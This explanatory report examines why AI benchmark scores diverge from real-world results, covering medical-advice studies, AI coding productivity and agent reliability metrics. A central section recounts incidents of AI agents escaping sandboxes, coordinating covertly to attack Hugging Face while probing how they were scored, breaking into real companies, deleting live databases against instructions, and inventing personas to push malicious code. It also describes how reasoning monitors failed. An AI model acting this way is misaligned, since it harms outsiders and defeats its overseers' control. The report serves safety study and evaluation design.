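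The models' answers also depended on small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests did not predict any of this. Bean and colleagues gave the models questions from medical licensing exams on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where people using it scored below 20%. Then they replaced the participants with AI models playing patients, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real people did. The simulated patients' results also did not predict which scenarios the real people would find difficult.

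This finding suggests that scores on τ-bench and other benchmarks with simulated customers may not carry over to real ones. A real customer may not supply the order number when asked or understand the reply, even if the simulated customer does. A simulation may still predict real results if a developer builds it from real conversations and checks it against them.

The experiment took place in 2024 with models that are now old. The participants were also imagining an illness, so they may have been less careful or less frightened than people with real symptoms. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them would also do better. Many of the failures came from what people told the model and how they interpreted its answers, and a model with more medical knowledge would not necessarily fix either problem.

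### Two medical findings that need care

Bengio and colleagues cite two other studies as evidence of the gap, but both are more complicated than their summary suggests. In the first, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained each of five models on conversations in which they had rewritten the AI's replies to sound warmer, then compared the warm models with the originals.

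On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of mathematics, the warm models did about as well as before, except for the smallest one, which did worse on MMLU. On four other sets of questions, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, the difference grew to 11.9 points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Training the models in the same way to sound cold did not reduce accuracy by a similar amount, so the warmth probably caused the drop.

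Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms appear only in deployment, but the study by Ibrahim and colleagues is better evidence for choosing tests carefully than for the limits of testing. Ibrahim and colleagues found these errors in the laboratory by adding sentences to widely used question sets. A developer who ran only MMLU and GSM8K would have missed the problem but could have found it before release with a wider set of tests.

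The other study involved more than 300,000 medical phone calls, which Bengio and colleagues describe as real interactions. The calls were real conversations, but the callers weren't patients. Hippocratic AI, which developed the system, says it hired 6,234 clinicians to make the test calls. The system was an agent for follow-up calls, patient education and administration, and was not meant to diagnose.

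In *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, clinicians tested a system that gives medical advice and reported its errors, which nurses and doctors then reviewed. The paper reports that correct advice rose from about 80% in the first version to 99.38% in the fourth. Advice that could cause minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.07%. The study shows that large-scale expert testing can find faults and that a developer can then fix many of them, but it doesn't show how often the system would fail with patients.

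*Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports that live calls revealed kinds of failure that curated data miss. The paper draws on more than 115 million live interactions with patients and over 500,000 test calls by clinicians. Patients speak indirectly and change language in the middle of a call, whereas a nurse playing a patient knows which symptoms matter and is likely to mention them.

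### When AI does better in use

Benchmarks can also make AI look less useful than it is. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that they can overestimate and underestimate progress at the same time. Leaked answers raise scores, while an agent that could do the task may fail for an incidental reason, such as a website blocking it or a test timing out. The paper recommends adding evaluations on long, messy, real-world tasks and introduces CRUX, a project to run them regularly.

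The strongest evidence that AI-written code is useful in practice comes from a software company that set its engineers a goal in June 2025 of doubling their output with AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many code changes a month as before the goal was set, and the company labelled about 90% of all changes as AI-written.

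AI may not have caused the whole increase. To separate its effect from other changes at the company, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. By this comparison, output rose by a factor of about 1.5. The effect on the company could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.09, because the researchers couldn't tell how much of the company-wide increase was due to AI.

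Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and the company's reviewers accepted AI-written changes as often as others, although the AI-written ones were larger. In METR's study, by contrast, about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough. But METR's agents worked alone and submitted their first attempt, whereas the company's developers could direct the AI, correct its work and respond to their colleagues' comments.

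The reviewers had also become less involved, and perhaps less demanding. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. With fewer people looking for mistakes, some may have gone unnoticed and so never been reverted. He and colleagues call their measures of quality coarse and say they miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

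The number of reverts can also grow while their share of changes stays stable. He and colleagues estimate that, at this company, each developer's reverts grew 1.4 times while their changes grew 1.8 times. The revert rate improved, but there were still more faulty changes to deal with. The company was also unusually well suited to using AI, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

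Data from AI developers also show a gap between benchmark scores and results in real use. METR estimated from its benchmark that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person two hours. In Anthropic's usage data, the model reached 50% on longer tasks. One likely reason is that users choose which tasks to give the model. A programmer who knows that the model is bad at a certain job will do that job without it, so the failure never enters the data. Users can also break up a long task and correct the model along the way, which METR's test does not allow.

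The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the same research examined a million chat conversations and a million records from Anthropic's developer interface, all from November 2025. Success rates fell as the work became more complex, and Anthropic roughly halved its forecast of the productivity gains from AI after taking failures into account. Usage data can therefore show both that a model handles longer tasks than a benchmark suggests and that it fails too often to justify earlier forecasts.

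### Four causes of the gap

No standard adjustment turns a benchmark score into a forecast of results in real use. Subtracting METR's 24 points from a customer-service agent's 97% would be meaningless, because the gap depends on the test's errors and omissions. The company has to check separately for four causes: wrong grading, leaked answers, missing people and missing context.

Grading errors can raise or lower a score, so the company should check both passes and failures. Suppose its grader wrongly passed 20 of the 970 tasks that the agent seemed to solve, and wrongly failed 5 of the other 30. The true score is then 95.5%, not 97%, and the company should expect 900 failures a day instead of 600. If its staff rechecked only the failures, they would find the 5 errors there and raise the score to 97.5%, further from the truth. Developers are tempted to do this because a passed test doesn't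 look like a problem.

Leaked answers nearly always make the score too high. They are a bigger risk with a public benchmark than with the company's own past cases, which a model's developer has probably never seen. If the company picks its model from a public ranking, it may choose one that ranks high because its training data included the benchmark's answers. The company can reduce this risk by testing the candidate models on recent cases that it has never published.

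Leaving people out of the test can bias the result in either direction, depending on who they are. The engineers in the study by He and colleagues could spot bad code and ask for something better, while many people in the medical experiment couldn't recognise good advice. Anthropic (2026) found that its more experienced users were more likely to get a successful response. This suggests that practice helps, but a customer who contacts an airline once a year won't get that practice.

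The company's 1,000 test requests were written by its staff, who know what information a refund requires. Suppose that one real customer in five leaves out something important, and that the agent solves only 80% of those requests. Its success rate becomes

0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.936

and the expected number of failures rises from 600 to 1,280 a day. If a trained clerk operated the agent on the customer's behalf, the clerk could ask for the missing facts and the rate might stay near 97%.

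Missing context is the broadest cause of the gap between benchmark scores and results in real use. A coding agent can fix a bug and still break a convention that every maintainer of the project knows. The age of the software also seems to matter. In a study by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. They note that this is consistent with an earlier field study, in which experienced open-source developers working on mature projects were 19% slower with AI.

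The company can test the effect of some kinds of context with little extra work. It could take its existing refund requests and add a sentence in which the customer is upset, wrongly claims that the policy allows 60 days, or mentions an earlier conversation with a clerk. The correct decision would usually stay the same, so the company could reuse its grading and count how many decisions changed.

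## What has gone wrong when agents acted on real systems?

Studies of code patches and medical advice measure failures that happen often enough to count. Most of what people know about rarer and more serious failures comes from individual incidents. Some happened to customers using an agent for ordinary work. Others happened in 2026, when agent tests run by developers and a government institute harmed or endangered outsiders.

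### An unwanted purchase and two deleted databases

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf, to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen, which cost about $31 with delivery. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of error and designed Operator to ask for approval before buying anything, but the safeguard failed.

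In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database that held records on more than 1,200 executives. Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent then wrote that the database could not be restored, but Lemkin tried a restore and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

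*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes a similar accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS had given a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent. The agent came across a mismatch in login credentials and, to fix it, deleted the company's database in nine seconds. Car rental firms lost access to their bookings and customer records during the 30-hour outage. PocketOS recovered its data two days later. The article wrongly describes Cursor as an Anthropic product. Anysphere makes it, but it was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

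When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive or irreversible actions without permission. The list is weak evidence of why the agent broke them, because a model can write a plausible explanation of a mistake without any record of what caused it.

In all three cases, the agent had been told not to do something but still had the power to do it. A company is in the same position as PocketOS if its customer-service agent can delete accounts and the only safeguard is an instruction not to. The severity of the damage depended on backups. Both deleted databases were recovered, but the agents would have behaved the same way if there had been no backups.

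An ordinary coding benchmark would probably not reveal this problem. Its tasks run on disposable copies of software, where deleting a database does no harm, and its score measures only whether the agent finished the job.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can exploit security flaws in a target program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, though they could install software from an internal package store. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

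Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages for each other in the package store. They also got onto the internet, where they found Hugging Face users' login credentials and used them to attack the platform.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving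 the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them too, so they looked for clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Some refused to take part, but more than 90% of 533 agents already active on the message board joined in.

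This is a problem for risk estimates as well as security. Estimates from test runs usually assume the runs are independent, but here hundreds of agents copied what one had discovered. Wijk and colleagues think the group also achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. A developer who had tested the agents one at a time would have underestimated what they could do together.

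According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with public models or datasets. Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, but it could not undo the copying of private data, some of which agents had put in a public dataset. The agents later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network, though OpenAI says they did not affect its customers' data.

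OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents first left notes in the package store on May 12, during training, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. The store broke down on July 4 under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents had a new message board a day later. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it.

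OpenAI had tested the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which the agents ran, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company later found that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI chose the dates that the independent investigation covered, which left out the first warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, and the investigators could not run the main model themselves. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, which makes their counts approximate.

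### Anthropic's agents break into real companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

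All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside testing firm, Irregular. Claude had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompt did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Anthropic, like OpenAI, had switched off the safeguards against hacking that it uses in its products.

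Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its fictional target, then discovered a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account. In its reasoning, the model described the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python code. It expected a fictional company to install the package, but 15 real systems installed it instead. One belonged to a security firm, and Claude used the firm's credentials to get into its database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

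An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after finding that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Its stopping was partly luck, since the model stopped only about one time in twenty when Anthropic replayed that part of the run.

In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

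Anthropic notified the organisations and began helping them repair the damage. As of July, it had reached two of the first three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### Deception in a British government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

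Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance prevented harm, rather than any technical barrier.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within about an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Some of the prompts contained errors that made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. Those errors can't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

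Five days after Anthropic's first report, OpenAI disclosed another case, described in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. In a test that Irregular ran, OpenAI's models also received internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

These incidents show that a badly contained pre-deployment test can affect real systems just as a deployment does. A company could make the same mistake with its customer-service agent by connecting the test version to its live payment system. Even the 970 tests that the agent passed would then do harm, because the company would pay real refunds for complaints its own staff had made up.

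### Why Anthropic's earlier tests gave no warning

At first Anthropic put most of the blame on the test set-up, arguing in July that the models had attacked real systems because they believed, perhaps reasonably, that everything they could reach was simulated. In its fuller assessment in September, it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

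The evidence for biased reasoning came mainly from Mythos 5. Only about 1% of the model's steps during the incident clearly described what it was seeing as a sign of the real internet. Anthropic then showed the same material, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as probably coming from real systems.

Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 settled on its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it continued the attack about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when Anthropic added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

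In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. An instruction that works at the start of a task may therefore lose its effect later. A company should test its agent's rule against deleting accounts at the end of long conversations as well as at the beginning.

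Anthropic had audited these models before release, but the audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. (Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended.) The company had seen milder forms of both faults, but it had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and also had no solution within the permitted scope. Testers in general face this difficulty, because conditions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination, and ten conditions that can each be present or absent produce 1,024 combinations.

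Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic worried that these exercises made the model lazy, so it left them out of the second version. In the audits, the second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, and the tests did not include the situation in which the difference mattered most. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

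### How newer models behaved in a simulation

Anthropic then built simulations of the missing situation. In one, a model had to find a flag that it could reach only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In a second set of simulations, models had software tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

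| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The 30% rate is still not reassuring, because Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had lower rates (21% and 22%), and Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 had both broken into real systems.

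The percentages are not estimates of how often the models would do harm in use. An AI auditor ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often customers give an agent an impossible task with unclear limits. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake, and Anthropic can't tell how much of the behaviour would carry over to situations the models believed were real.

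Anthropic also simulated a simpler version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the models in the table carried it out, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's view that cheating learned in training contributed to the real attack, although it doesn't prove that the same thing happened in OpenAI's models.

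### What the developers changed

The organisations made similar changes because their tests had failed in similar ways. Each had relied heavily on one barrier or on the agents' own restraint, and had nothing to stop an agent that went too far.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused its cybersecurity tests and built software that detects and blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also wrote rules for the outside firms that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. These firms should keep tests off the internet by default and check this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, and monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works.

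The prompt must now state which systems the agent may attack, and must phrase limits as instructions. If the prompt says "You do not have internet access" but somebody has left the connection open, the agent may conclude that whatever it finds online is simulated. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would still be clear in that situation.

OpenAI built more isolated sandboxes. It now also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI also paused some training of its newest models and is teaching models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. AISI is adding live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and checks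 that tasks are solvable. Such limits make a test safer but can make it less realistic.

Monitoring also has weaknesses. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's case, however, the monitor flagged the problem only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. A developer may therefore need to run a monitor both with and without the agent's reasoning.

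Anthropic has added the new simulations to its standard pre-release tests. It is also adapting its audits to cover runs with thousands of steps, impossible tasks and groups of agents. These changes should catch repeats of the 2026 incidents, but Anthropic expects other gaps remain.

### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of uses, but incident reports usually give only the number of failures. Suppose firms with customer-service agents report two wrongly deleted accounts in a year. If 100 firms each handle 20,000 requests a day, that is one deletion in 365 million requests. If only one firm uses such an agent, at the same daily volume, it is one in 3.65 million. The news reports would look the same in both cases. Nobody has published how many times people had used Cursor or Replit's agent without losing a database.

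Even when the number of runs is known, the rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. It covered runs in which Claude could have had internet access, though it missed some of them. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, and all of its agents had internet access. In Anthropic's simulation, which was designed to provoke misbehaviour, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. None of these figures measures how likely an agent is to attack a stranger while doing ordinary work.

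That chance is probably much lower, because products have safeguards that these tests left out. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. But the deletions at PocketOS and in Lemkin's project happened in ordinary products, so the usual safeguards do not prevent every serious accident.

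Reporting is also selective. A deleted database is hard to overlook, but two of the companies that Claude broke into had not noticed. Anthropic found its incidents only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed one. A developer that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will appear to have more accidents than one that does neither. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

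METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects known cases and rates how far each agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it concealed. In 25 cases, the agent did both. In five, it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. The collection helps in designing tests because it shows what kinds of failure are possible. But it grows as METR finds more cases, so a longer list could mean that agents have become more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that METR has searched harder.

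Investigators need more than a list to learn how often such behaviour occurs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search training data for earlier examples.

A company can calculate a failure rate for its own agent more easily, because it knows how many requests the agent has handled. But it still has to check requests that nobody complained about. If it checks a random sample of 500 of a day's 20,000 requests and finds 20 failures, it can estimate about 800 failures for the day, even if only 50 customers complained.

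## What should be measured besides the success rate?

A company can learn how often its agent fails by checking a sample of the agent's work. It also needs to know whether the agent would fail on the same request tomorrow, and whether the agent can tell when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure such properties separately from success. They took consistency, robustness, predictability and safety from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided these four dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

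### Two agents that each solve 90% of tasks

Suppose the company tests two new agents on the same 100 tasks and runs each task many times. The steady agent always solves the same 90 tasks and always fails the other ten. The erratic agent solves each task nine times out of ten. Both succeed 90% of the time on average, so the company could not distinguish them by running the test only once.

Outcome consistency does tell them apart. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a given task, and there are T tasks, then

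outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The steady agent scores 1, and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.

The difference is larger on pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of k attempts. The steady agent's pass^8 is still 90%, but the erratic agent's is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It is higher for the erratic agent, which almost never fails eight times in a row.

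The company's choice of agent should depend on whether it can spot failures. If the steady agent's ten failures all involve gift cards, the company can send gift-card requests to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest. The erratic agent can fail on any kind of request, and it may give different answers to two customers with identical claims. But a second attempt will usually correct its failures, if somebody notices them and can undo the damage.

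A developer has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent solves a task in c of n runs, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, count the ways of choosing k runs and take the share in which every chosen run succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the tasks

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

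It also helps to look at the results for each task as well as the average. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves, as METR did for GPT-5. A task that the agent never solves may point to a missing tool or an unclear rule, whereas one that it sometimes solves shows that the agent can solve it, but not reliably.

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that accompanies the study by Rabanser and colleagues, the least accurate agent solved 16.7% of tasks and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while one that solved 71.1% scored 0.71.

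The lowest possible score also rises with accuracy. It is 0.64 for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, so the erratic agent is as inconsistent as an agent with that accuracy can be. At 99% accuracy, the minimum is 0.96. Comparisons are therefore fairest between agents of similar accuracy.

Five runs per task, the number that Rabanser and colleagues used, can make an agent look more consistent than it is. The erratic agent would solve 59% of tasks in all five runs by luck, and its consistency score would average about 0.71 instead of the true 0.64. An error in the first version of the paper made agents look less consistent than they were. A task with four successes in five runs scored zero, the score for an agent whose success is a coin toss. The corrected formula gives 0.36.

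### The twelve metrics

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether repeated runs use the same types of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether repeated runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost and time vary between runs |
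| Robustness | Fault | How well accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How well accuracy holds up when data formats or tool names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How well accuracy holds up when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
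| Predictability | Brier score | How close each confidence rating is to the actual result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The three robustness metrics have the same form. For faults and reworded prompts, they are

fault robustness = accuracy with faults / normal accuracy

prompt robustness = accuracy with reworded instructions / normal accuracy

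with a maximum of 1. Suppose the company rewrites its 1,000 test requests in the way that customers type, and its agent's successes fall from 970 to 873. Its prompt robustness is 873/970, or 0.90. This sounds like a small loss, but the failure rate has risen from 3% to 12.7%. With 20,000 requests a day, that means 2,540 failures instead of 600.

To measure calibration, the evaluator asks the agent how confident it is in each result and puts results with similar confidence into the same group. If a group holds n of the N results, then

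calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |success rate of the group − average confidence of the group|

An agent that reports 97% confidence on every request, and is right 97% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is useless for deciding which requests a clerk should check. Discrimination measures this second ability. The evaluator pairs every success with every failure and calculates

discrimination = pairs in which the success had higher confidence / all pairs

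A score of 1 means that every success had higher confidence than every failure, and guessing gives about 0.5.

Suppose the company has enough clerks to check a tenth of the day's requests, and it gives them the 2,000 in which the agent is least confident. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it succeeds, those 2,000 will contain about 60 of the day's 600 failures. If the agent discriminates well enough that 80% of its failures fall in that group, the clerks will see 480 of them.

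The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues use it as their overall predictability score, but an accurate agent can score high even if its confidence doesn't help identify its failures. For example, an agent that succeeds 97% of the time scores 0.97 if it reports being certain of success on every task. The company would learn more from the discrimination score.

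### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has a separate score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

An AI model judges whether the agent broke a rule and how serious the violation was. A mild violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. If the agent broke several rules in one task, only the worst violation counts.

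Averaging safety with other scores can hide rare disasters, so Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint that good scores elsewhere cannot offset. For example, if an agent scores 0.90 on each of the other three dimensions and commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks, including its safety score of 0.99 would raise its average to about 0.92. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further and does not combine the metrics at all.

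Even on its own, the safety score can hide how severe an agent's violations are. An agent with mild violations in 4% of tasks and an agent with serious violations in 1% both score 0.99, because a serious violation counts only four times as much as a mild one. In the earlier comparison of agents A and B, a deleted account cost 10,000 times as much as an ordinary failure. A company that can estimate its own costs should use them instead of the standard weights.

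### What improved across 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

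Each agent attempted each task five times, with the model's randomness set to zero where the developer allowed it. The researchers then injected faults into 20% of tool calls, changed the format of data and tools, and had an AI model reword each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another AI model checked the trajectories for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a missed identity check.

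Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Calibration and rule-following improved most. Recent models, especially Anthropic's, gave confidence ratings closer to their actual success rates, although most were still very overconfident on τ-bench. The newest models also broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, which is a concern for companies whose agents issue refunds.

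Agents' ability to tell their own failures from their successes (discrimination) improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, most agents did no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability. If a company sent these agents' least confident cases to clerks, most of the failures would still go unchecked.

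Agents also often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to use the same types of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less consistent, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

The combined figures on Princeton's tracker are a little more encouraging. The four most accurate agents had outcome consistency scores of 0.81 to 0.87, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the other eleven. Some of that advantage exists because the minimum score rises with accuracy.

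Nearly all the agents coped well with failing tools, but the test may have been mild. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before it passes the error to the agent. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding, so the agent would see an error on only about 2% of all calls. Reworded instructions caused more trouble. On GAIA, several models did much worse when the same question was reworded, possibly because they then searched the web differently.

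Princeton added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 after publishing the first results. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but reliability rose more slowly than accuracy, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. An agent's results can also differ greatly between benchmarks; for example, Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency score of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

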